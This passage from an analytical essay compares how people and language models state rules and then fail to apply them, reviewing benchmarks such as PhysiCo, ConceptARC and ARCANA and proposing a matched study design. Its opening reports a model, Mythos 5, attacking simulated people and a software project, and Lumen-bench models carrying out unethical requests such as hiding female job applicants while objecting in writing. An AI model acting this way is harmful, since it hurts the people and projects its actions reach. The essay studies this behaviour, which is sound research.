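One way to tell these apart is to give the model good evidence that the people are real. If a mistaken belief was causing the attacks, correcting it should stop them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 did not seem to act correctly on such evidence, which is evidence against a simple mistake. This isn't conclusive, because the model could have failed to take in what it was shown. The replays are also harder to interpret because the people in them really were simulated, and a model could have detected this even if the reasons it gave were bad.

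People also act against moral rules that they endorse. The psychologist Daniel Batson asked participants to divide an attractive task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger. Typically 70% to 80% took the attractive task, but when asked later, fewer than one in ten said this was the most moral choice. Few people would conclude that the participants didn't understand fairness. This kind of gap between rule and action is ordinary, although the stakes here were trivial compared with attacking a software project.

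Models sometimes object to a request and still act on it in the same session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models a set of office tools and clearly unethical requests, such as hiding all female job applicants. When models made substantive use of a tool, they combined a harmful action with a written refusal or objection in 8.57% of cases. That is about 1,440 of 194,400 trials, or under 1%. The true number may be lower, because a person checked a small sample of the automatic labels and found that only two-thirds of those in this category were correct. Some of the models may also have acted first and objected afterwards.

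A short instruction to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests made a much bigger difference, reducing the share of trials in which the models carried out harmful requests from 13.64% to 2.76%. This could mean that the models knew the requests were wrong and needed only a reminder. But the instruction also specified what their operator wanted, which may have given them a new reason to refuse.

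## Studies that tested people and models on both halves of the gap

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that tested only people or only models. Others, like the relativity test, gave both the same problems without asking either to state a rule first. A few studies come closer to a matched comparison, in which people and models get the same tasks for both stating a rule and applying it.

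Calculating a human conditional failure rate requires testing the same people on both halves. Suppose 80% of one class can state a law and 60% of a similar class can apply it. Among students who can state the law, the share who can't apply it could be anywhere from 25% (if everyone who can apply it can also state it) to 50% (if everyone who can't state it can still apply it).

### Writing an answer and choosing one

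*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always have to understand first. If so, a person who writes as well as a model should understand the material better than the model does.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation. The models wrote answers, which crowdworkers judged, and also had to pick the correct answer from several options. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the other options were off topic but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people did well on both.

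No person was tested on both halves. The human-written answers were reference answers that came with the datasets, and the crowdworkers only chose answers.

In another experiment, the models answered questions about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' text better than the models did. The researchers did not test people on their own writing because they assumed people would get nearly everything right. That is plausible for a paragraph someone has just written, but it should have been tested.

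Neither experiment asked anyone to state a rule, so the results are closer to incoherence, like GPT-4o's rejection of its own rhyme, than to a knowing–doing gap. The models tested are now several generations old.

### Recognising gravity in coloured squares

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) tests whether models can use what they can state. Its benchmark, PhysiCo, covers 52 high-school physics concepts, such as gravity and inertia. In the language half, models matched concepts to Wikipedia definitions that had the concepts' names removed, and wrote their own descriptions. GPT-4 matched 95% correctly, and human graders found no factual errors in its descriptions.

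In the other half, a model saw three pairs of small coloured grids and chose which of four concepts they illustrated, so guessing would score 25%. For gravity, a few squares representing an apple might be in a tree in the first grid and on the ground in the second. The researchers had two sets of 200 questions drawn for the test and made a third from existing grid puzzles that reminded their annotators of a physics concept.

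| Who | Drawn, set 1 | Drawn, set 2 | Existing puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, images (2024) | 52.3% | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o, grids as numbers (2024) | 34.0% | 31.3% | 35.5% |
| o1, images (2024) | 53.0% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| o3-mini, grids as numbers (2025) | 46.0% | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, grids as numbers (2025) | 41.5% | 29.5% | 55.0% |

The researchers report that models are about 40 points behind people. That is right for the drawn questions, but DeepSeek-R1 was only 23 points behind on the existing puzzles.

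Three people answered each grid question. They did not do the language half, and they could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they were unsure of, so we can't calculate a human conditional failure rate. If all of them could have stated the definitions, the rate would be about 8% to 11% on the drawn questions, compared with roughly half for GPT-4o with images. Even if a few of them were unsure of the definitions, that would not eliminate such a large difference. People did have an advantage, because other people drew the grids and decided what they meant.

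The researchers argue that unfamiliarity with grids doesn't explain the models' results, partly because GPT-4o correctly described the objects and their changes in 86.7% of a sample of grid pairs. They also gave GPT-4 nine worked examples about other concepts, and its score fell from 41.3% to 32.8%. Training two small models, Mistral and Llama 3, on grid data didn't help either, but both were guessing to begin with, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

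The format seems to explain part of the gap. On the drawn questions, GPT-4o scored 14 to 18 points higher with images than with rows of numbers, but it was still about 40 points behind people.

DeepSeek-R1 seems to have misunderstood the task. It looked for an exact rule that would predict each second grid from the first, which works for the existing puzzles but not for drawings that only illustrate an idea. The researchers suspect that a clearer prompt would help but did not try one. Nobody seems to have published PhysiCo results for 2026 models.

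### Stating the rule and drawing the grid

The existing puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier version with 480 test grids, built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside".

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models for a rule in words and a finished grid in the same response. They judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. Some rules fit all the examples but missed that idea. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to find the least frequent numbers and take the second smallest, which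 happened to give the right answer.

The table shows how many of the 480 grids fell into each group when the models could also run code. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column is the share of intended rules that came with a wrong grid.

| Model (all 2025) | Intended rule, right grid | Intended rule, wrong grid | Other rule, right grid | Conditional failure rate |
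|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 264 | 11 | 99 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 210 | 11 | 80 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 212 | 64 | 49 | 23% |
| o3, images | 98 | 94 | 42 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 19 | 50 | 13 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 22 | 91 | 6 | 81% |

When the grids were given as numbers, o3 and Gemini hardly ever stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Claude's rate is higher, partly because it wrote about 20 correct grids in the wrong format. If all of those grids came with the intended rule, counting them as correct would lower its rate to about 16%.

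With images, all three models had large gaps, mostly because they misread the pictures. Beger and colleagues judged that o3's grid matched its stated rule in 97% of the image puzzles they could assess. They also found visual errors, such as the wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in 49%. So o3 usually applied a suitable rule to a grid it had misread, much as GPT-5.2 applied sound physics after misreading the drone.

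The human results come from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), in which 415 people attempted the puzzles as images. The researchers asked for a description only after someone had solved a puzzle, so nobody knows how many of the people who drew a wrong grid had worked out the rule.

We can still set limits on the human rate. Out of every 100 first attempts, about 73 produced the right grid, and about 54 of these came with a rule that clearly captured the intended idea. The other 27 failed. If everyone who failed had found the intended rule, the conditional failure rate would be 27 ÷ (54 + 27), or 33%. If none of them had, it would be zero. The true rate is somewhere between these limits. It is above zero because *The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes near misses by people who had obviously grasped the idea. One of them copied an object into a rectangle as required, but also deleted the original.

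Even the highest possible human rate is therefore below all three models' rates with images, but it may well be above o3's 4% and Gemini's 5% with numbers.

o3 also got the right grid without the intended rule more often than people did. This was true of about 27% of its correct grids when it was given numbers, compared with about 7% of people's. Nearly a fifth of the human rules were too unclear to classify, and excluding them raises the human figure to 9%. The comparison is still uneven, because people saw colours instead of numbers and could not have used a shortcut based on colour codes. As Beger and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested people on the numbers.

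Most of these results come from a single run. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, presented as numbers, each model's overall scores were fairly stable, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of those grids. The counts therefore describe a general tendency, and a model that missed the idea behind a particular puzzle might well find it on another attempt.

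Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) came closest to a rerun in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them to open-weight models as numbers. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.5% of grids correct, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. On the puzzles that Qwen did not fully solve, it must still have got at least about half the grids right on average. It may have had the right rule and made mistakes in applying it, or had a rule that works only for some grids. Asking it to state the rule would have helped to tell which, but the scores cover only the grids.

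### People who described the idea and drew it wrong

In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) had the same people do both halves, whether or not they succeeded. ARCANA has 200 grid puzzles based on real objects and events. In one, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both turn into cold water. Six squares of ice and four of hot water should become ten squares of cold water. Someone could recognise that the puzzle shows melting ice and still draw only nine squares.

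Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, each with a finished grid and a short description of what the puzzle reminded them of. A description counted as correct if it captured the core of the rule, so "little devils" was accepted for a puzzle about cats. About 11% of the answers had the right idea but one or two stray squares, which Chen and colleagues call typos.

They print the full breakdown only in a chart, but their other statistics are enough to reconstruct it. Without the typos, 1,483 answers remain, of which 968 had the right grid. Only one set of counts fits these totals together with the published correlation (0.391) and odds ratio (25.6):

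| | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description | 955 | 382 |
| Wrong description | 13 | 133 |

The human conditional failure rate is 382 ÷ 1,337, or about 29%. If we assume that the grids with typos also came with correct descriptions, the rate is 25% when we count those grids as correct and 37% when we count them as wrong. The participants were university students who had up to five days, could take breaks and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

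Some of the 382 probably knew less than the figure suggests. "Melting ice" names the idea but leaves out that the number of squares must stay the same, so a person could give a correct description without knowing the whole rule. The same author graded all the answers, and might have read a vague description more generously when the grid beside it was right. Such leniency would help explain why only 13 people solved a puzzle without describing it correctly.

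All four models date from late 2025. When the prompt encouraged analogies and included images, Gemini 3 Pro gave a correct analogy for 91.5% of the puzzles and GPT-5.2 for 79.5%. But in six attempts at each puzzle, Gemini solved only 28.7% and GPT-5.2 about 42%, even with typos accepted. The paper doesn't report how often a model did both on the same puzzle, but we can again calculate a minimum failure rate. Even if Gemini gave a correct analogy for every puzzle it solved, it failed to solve (91.5 − 28.7) ÷ 91.5, or 69%, of the puzzles for which it gave a correct analogy. For GPT-5.2, the minimum is 47%.

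The comparable human rate is 25%, and people had only one attempt. So people and models had a gap in the same direction, but the models' gap was two to three times as large. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, and higher settings might have narrowed the gap.

Chen and colleagues' main comparison makes the models look closer to people than they were. It counts a puzzle as solved if GPT-5.2 solved it in any of 12 attempts, which gives the model a score of 48% without typos, against 58% for people on their single attempt. On single attempts, GPT-5.2 solved 17%.

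Some of the models' slips also differed from people's. People tended to leave out a square or forget to erase something. In a puzzle about stacked cups, Gemini shifted the upper part of one stack a column to the right, which split a cup in two. A person drawing with coloured squares would see that at once, but Gemini was writing rows of numbers, where the same mistake is an extra zero between the two stacks in each of the first 13 rows.

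### Which half is harder

The half that models did better varied across these studies, so they don't support a general rule that models explain well and act badly. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, producing an answer was the easier half for models. In another study, when grids were given as numbers, o3 produced the right grid without stating the intended rule nine times as often as it stated the rule but produced the wrong grid. When the grids were given as images, the second outcome was about twice as common as the first. The direction of the gap also reversed between Chacón Sartori's compiler and training experiments.

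The input format seems to explain much of this. A model that receives a grid as numbers can often calculate the answer without noticing what a person would notice. A model that receives an image may easily name the idea but put the squares in the wrong places. People have no trouble seeing the squares, yet in ARCANA they too were far more likely to describe a puzzle correctly but fail to solve it than to solve it but describe it incorrectly.

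No other group seems to have repeated Beger and colleagues' pairing of rules and grids, or the ARCANA tests on newer models. *H-ARC* (2024) may already contain more human evidence. It collects attempts at the original ARC puzzles by about 1,700 people, with descriptions in their own words that still need detailed analysis. If it includes descriptions from people who drew the wrong grid, it could supply the human data missing from the ConceptARC study.

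## How to design a matched comparison

ARCANA had the same people describe and solve each puzzle, but did not report how often a model did both. In the ConceptARC studies, models both stated the rule and drew the grid, but people who drew a wrong grid did not have to state the rule. A study that had people and models state and apply every rule, and reported how often each did both, could be fairly small. It might cover 20 rules, with one question that asks for each rule and two that require using it. Ten could be rules that few people have a competing idea about, such as the ABAB rhyme scheme, and ten could be rules that many people do, such as Newton's third law. The study would include both kinds because the boldest claim about models concerns a rule of the first kind, while the best evidence about people concerns rules of the second.

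No one seems to have run such a study, and the results given for it below are invented to show how the calculations work.

### Whom to test

Beginners who have just read a rule show how well people can apply it from the statement alone. If even a few of them have a particular gap between knowing and doing, the claim that no human has it is false. Beginners are otherwise a poor match for language models, because a model has probably seen the rule thousands of times, often beside worked examples.

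Students who have finished a course are the right group for checking whether a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands, because exams make that assumption mainly about them. Experts are the closest match to models in stating rules. Both can state nearly every rule, so the conditional failure rate excludes few of either. But if experts rarely fail to use a rule and models often do, that doesn't show that the models' gap is different in kind, because a model might resemble a student with an expert's memory for definitions.

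A researcher who can test only one group should probably choose the students. Testing only experts would encourage what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls anthropofabulation, scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For example, Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a small child would almost certainly score low for behaviour on Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how brain-like a model is, despite having a human brain.

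Scores also depend on how researchers recruit and pay people. *H-ARC* warns that its averages describe what an internet worker typically does at a given rate of pay. Paying only for correct answers, or adding time pressure, might have changed them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who use a human baseline to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. These requirements are sensible for any study of this sort, but they concern disclosure, so a baseline from a small, unrepresentative sample could still meet them.

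### Why a failure can hide knowledge

Firestone's main argument relies on a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do when they have to show it. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity.

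Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim, with people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it more credible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, not just the means to speak.

Firestone suggests three ways to remove such obstacles when comparing people with machines, mostly using examples from image recognition.

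One way to match the comparison is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image classifier label it a dog, and people usually can't see the changes. When researchers first passed the images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool the classifiers made the cat look doglike to people too.

Another way to match the comparison is to give people the machine's limitation. Some classifiers label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less bizarre given that they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. People given such a list pick the machine's answer more often than chance. The same approach would suit ConceptARC, where people could attempt the grids as rows of numbers.

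Sometimes the fairest test uses different materials for people and models. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy seemed to decline gradually when researchers chose the patches using human results, but it also collapsed when they chose patches using the classifiers' own results. In a physics test, the equivalent might be to give models a written description of each picture.

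This last approach is risky because researchers who can keep changing the materials until the scores match will probably succeed. They should decide on the changes beforehand and check that a written description doesn't also reveal which rule to use.

Firestone also describes a difference that remained after these adjustments. Standard image classifiers could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was no better than chance after a million. He took this as good evidence of a deep difference between people and those classifiers. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for some visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required them. Even a difference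 found in a fair test may therefore apply only to the machines tested, or to how researchers trained them.

### Two biases and a possible excuse

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply Firestone's distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking this second possibility auxiliary oversight, and they describe three possible causes.

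A model may fail a test because the test requires something irrelevant to the ability in question, or because the model has too little computation to work out the answer, like a student who fails a sum in her head but gets it right on paper. One example is Huginn-0125, an experimental 2025 model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

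The third cause is interference. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, can learn a general method while memorised answers still disrupt it. This looks similar to an old habit overriding a rule in a person, so people and models might share this cause.

The danger is that people can excuse any failure in this way. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about puzzles in which a solver has to work out how one string of letters was changed, then change another string in the same way. Language models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without running code. People have to keep track of positions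 too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

A control question could check whether a model can count positions when no analogy is involved. If it can, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for its failure on the analogy. Researchers also need to decide in advance which demands are irrelevant. In a study of knowing–doing gaps, noticing that a rule applies is part of doing, so a model or student that doesn't notice has failed at something the test is meant to measure.

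The other bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model has no real ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. Although they accept that research has to start from human abilities, they argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, however unfamiliar the method. This is right, but a model's failures could still differ in kind from people's. A model might be fully competent at using a rule and still sometimes fail for a reason that never affects people.

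### Giving people and models the same test

People and models should get the same questions, and the questions should be new so that models can't have memorised them. A few people should try them first. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people samples from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, their answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, the figure was 45%, which is worse than guessing.

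Ying and colleagues recommend using people's answers as the standard when measuring how human-like a model is. That suits judgements about supportiveness, but not questions about Newton's third law, which is correct even if most of a class gets it wrong. They accept that some tasks have an objective standard. When a rule determines the correct answer, a trial run with people is mainly useful for finding ambiguous questions. Ying and colleagues note that people may disagree because the case is unclear or because they read the question differently.

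Instructions need just as much care. In Andrew Lampinen's tests with nested sentences, models matched people once the prompt contained two examples. Lappin reports that these examples still gave the models less information than people had received in their instructions.

In a study of knowing–doing gaps, an example of a rule in use partly teaches the skill being tested, so practice should use a rule that is not in the test. For instance, everyone could define alliteration, write a phrase that has it, and then see the correct answers.

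The format of a question also affects how well a model does. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder ways of asking the same question, using 13 models from 2023 and 2024. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the harder format, the model writes its own answer. In the easier one, researchers check whether it assigns a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. The harder format hurt small models more than large ones on analogies, word prediction and grammar, but the effect of size was not significant on puzzles like this one. In one model that they followed through its training, the harder format also mattered less over time.

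Hu and Frank tested only models without post-training, and they acknowledge that their idea of a "demand" is informal. They treat choosing an answer as easier than writing one, but models in *The Generative AI Paradox* often did better at writing because the wrong options were subtle. If people and models write out a rule and then choose an answer from a list, some of their apparent knowing–doing gap may come from the change in format. To avoid this, half of the knowing questions and half of the doing questions should ask for a written answer, and the rest should offer a choice.

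Some other conditions are harder to equate:

- **Order.** Stating a rule may remind someone to use it. Half of the people and half of the model runs should get the application questions first.
- **Memory.** People remember their earlier answers, so the closest match is a model that has the whole test in one conversation. Running the model with separate prompts as well would show how much this matters.
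- **Working.** If people have scratch paper, models should be allowed to write out their reasoning. If models can run code, people should have a computer.
- **Time.** Nobody knows how many tokens equal a minute of thought. The best option is to give both sides a tight limit and a generous one, and see whether either gap changes.
- **Fatigue.** As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, an algorithm doesn't tire. People need breaks, and each of them should get the questions in a different random order. Otherwise everyone will be tired for the same questions, and their errors will look more alike than they are.

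### How many people is a model?

Running one model 30 times shows how much that model varies between runs, but not how much models differ from each other. Researchers should therefore include many people and many models, test each person at least twice, and sample each model repeatedly.

Ying and colleagues point out that one person's errors tend to be more alike than errors from different people. They think a realistic model of a population would have to imitate individuals who are each fairly consistent, and then combine them. Many answers drawn from a single inconsistent model could match the population's overall percentages without resembling any person's answers.

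If 100 students each answer questions on 20 rules, there are 2,000 pairs of stating and applying, but only 100 students. One way to calculate a margin of error is to draw 100 students at random from the group, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result with all of each student's answers. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result varies. For a claim about language models in general, researchers should draw whole models in the same way. With three models, there is very little to draw from, however many runs each one had.

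A dozen models may be less varied than a dozen people. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 image classifiers with human observers in three experiments and found that the classifiers' errors coincided with one another more than people's did. Language models also share much of their training text, so choosing models from different developers adds only limited variety.

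### The excess gap

Suppose 90 of 100 students can state a rule, and 27 of those 90 fail a question that requires it. Their conditional failure rate is 27 ÷ 90, or 0.30. But some of the 27 may be able to use the rule and have made a slip. To estimate how many, researchers can give everyone a second question of equal difficulty. Students who got the first question right have shown at least once that they can use the rule, so their failure rate on the second is a rough measure of how often such students slip.

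excess gap = conditional failure rate − twin failure rate

Suppose 66 students pass the first question, of whom 63 can state the rule and three can't. If 10 of the 66 fail the twin, the twin failure rate is about 0.15, and the excess gap is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. So being able to state the rule predicts a correct next answer less well than having used it once, by 15 percentage points.

Among students who state the rule, the share who can't use it is slightly larger than the excess gap. If a share g of them never succeed and the rest slip 15% of the time, then g + 0.15(1 − g) = 0.30, so g is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%.

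Two models could have the same conditional failure rate as the students and still be very different, as these invented figures show.

| Who | Fails after stating the rule | Fails the twin after passing once | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Model A fails to use a rule almost as often after using it successfully as after stating it correctly, so it looks unreliable everywhere. Model B almost always succeeds with the rules it can use, but it can also state many rules that it can't use. Excluding slips, only Model B has much of a knowing–doing gap.

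One of the measure's several weaknesses is that guessing makes it too small. Suppose 100 people state a rule, 80 of them always use it correctly, and 20 guess on yes-or-no questions. Ten people fail the first question, and of the 90 who pass, five fail its twin. The excess gap is 0.10 − 0.06, or about 0.04, although a fifth of the group can't use the rule. Doubling both failure rates, as in the potemkin study, raises the gap only to about 0.09. If nobody could get the questions right by luck, the excess gap would be 0.20.

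The twins should also differ only in names, numbers and other details that don't affect how hard it is to recognise the rule. About four-fifths of Halloun and Hestenes's students who chose the right path for a projectile chose a wrong one for a rocket. If the rocket question served as the twin, the excess gap might be zero or even negative, which would hide a real difficulty with using the principle. A third question in a new setting can measure how far the ability extends.

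Finally, a difference between two rates is imprecise, which is one reason to use 20 rules. With only one rule and the 100 students, the 95% confidence interval for the excess gap would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.28, if we treat the two rates as independent.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

Two groups can have equal gaps and fail on completely different questions. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with a statistic called error consistency:

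κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two test-takers agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose two students each get 70 of 100 questions right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail exactly the same questions. In two of the three experiments Geirhos and colleagues ran, κ between people and image classifiers was close to zero, while people agreed with each other well above chance.

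*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ is hard to interpret when one side is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a student gets 70 of 100 questions right and a model gets 95. Even if the student also missed all five questions the model missed, κ would be only about 0.22. A very accurate model can therefore look unlike people just because it makes few errors. To avoid this, Klein and colleagues recommend using questions that people get right about half the time. Researchers could also include weaker models whose scores are close to people's.

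The statistic is also noisy. Even with 400 questions, the confidence interval for a single pair spans about 0.2. The study proposed here has only 40 application questions, so κ for one student and one model would be almost meaningless. Averaging over many pairs helps only partly, because they all share the same 40 questions. To measure error consistency properly, the researchers would need several hundred questions and several sessions.

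People also differ a lot from each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, reports κ for all 45 pairs among ten observers. The average was 0.489, but the values ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a κ of 0.2 would be well below the average but still within the human range. The fairest procedure is to compare each person with all the others, and then each model with the same people.

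κ has another limitation, because it ignores which wrong answer someone gives. If a student thinks the truck exerts the larger force and a model answers that neither vehicle exerts any, κ counts them as agreeing. Researchers should therefore also report how often two test-takers who both fail a question give the same wrong answer, and compare that with the rate between two people. This avoids the main difficulty with Liu and colleagues' alignment score, which had no baseline on real questions.

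Similar errors don't prove a similar method. Geirhos and colleagues note that two sorting programs can work quite differently and always produce the same list. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that people and models can behave differently even when their scores are similar. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, 50 times each. On the 13 tasks where scores did not differ significantly, a classifier that used details such as the order of clicks separated people from models with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for one that used only scores.

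Part of that difference may come from the interface, since the models worked from screenshots and sent their actions through software. Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people and machines apart. A classifier could probably also separate teenagers from pensioners on many of the same tasks, so being separable doesn't establish a difference in kind. Rmus and colleagues also found that Centaur, a language model trained on millions of human choices, behaved much more like people on the three tasks where they tested it, so at least some of the difference depends on training.

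### Asking again and giving a hint

A second test a week or two later would show whether errors last. A student who repeats the same wrong answer probably has a misconception, one who gives a different wrong answer may be improvising, and one who now answers correctly may have slipped the first time. The models should answer the same questions again in fresh prompts, along with reworded versions. People changed almost a third of their answers within a week in Lasry and colleagues' study, so it is not strange in itself for a model to change its answers.

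The second session could also test incoherence. Everyone could write an example of each concept in the first session, then judge their own examples mixed in with other people's in the second. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases on this test, which apparently nobody has given to people. It bears directly on the claim that no human would answer as GPT-4o did about "out" and "soft".

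Hints can help find the cause of a failure. Researchers could first tell people and models that one of the rules they stated may be useful, then name the rule, and then work through a similar case. Someone who succeeds after the first hint probably hadn't noticed that the rule applied, while someone who needs the worked case probably noticed but couldn't fit the rule to the situation. Noticing that a rule applies and fitting it to the situation are Ryle's two steps. If the same hints help people and models equally often, a shared cause becomes more plausible.

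The hints must also follow some correct answers, because anyone may change an answer when challenged. A simple correction is:

net recovery = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers spoiled

Suppose a hint leads students to correct 18 of 27 wrong answers and change 3 of 63 right answers to wrong ones. Their net recovery is 67% − 5%, or 62 points. If a model also corrects 18 of 27 but changes 40 of 63 right answers to wrong ones, its net recovery is only 3 points. The hint didn't help the model use the rule, and seems mostly to have made it change its answers.

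### Which results would count for what

Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they collect any data, because almost any difference can seem profound once the results are in. The table is meant for studies that test beginners, students and experts, and check that everyone can read the questions.

| Result | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Models and people have excess gaps of different sizes, but the same hints help both | Pattern | The size differs, and the causes may be shared |
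| Models fail mostly on rules like ABAB, and people mostly on rules like Newton's third law | Pattern | The gaps appear in different tasks |
| Models have an excess gap on rules like ABAB, and no human group has one on any rule | Kind | No group tested shows the gap, though children or patients still might |
| Models often reject their own examples, and even beginners almost never do | Kind | People's errors are orderly by comparison |
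| Hints that help every human group have no net effect on models, even models with similar scores | Kind | The failures probably have different causes |
| Models and people fail the same questions, give the same wrong answers and respond to the same hints | Neither | The gaps look alike |
| Models fail the twin about as often as they fail after stating the rule | Neither | Little is left of the gap once slips are removed |
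| The models' gap disappears when text replaces pictures | Neither | The models had trouble reading the questions |
| κ is low, but the models are far more accurate than people | Neither | κ could not have been high |
| Models use a different internal method, but fail and recover as people do | Neither | A different method need not cause a different sort of failure |
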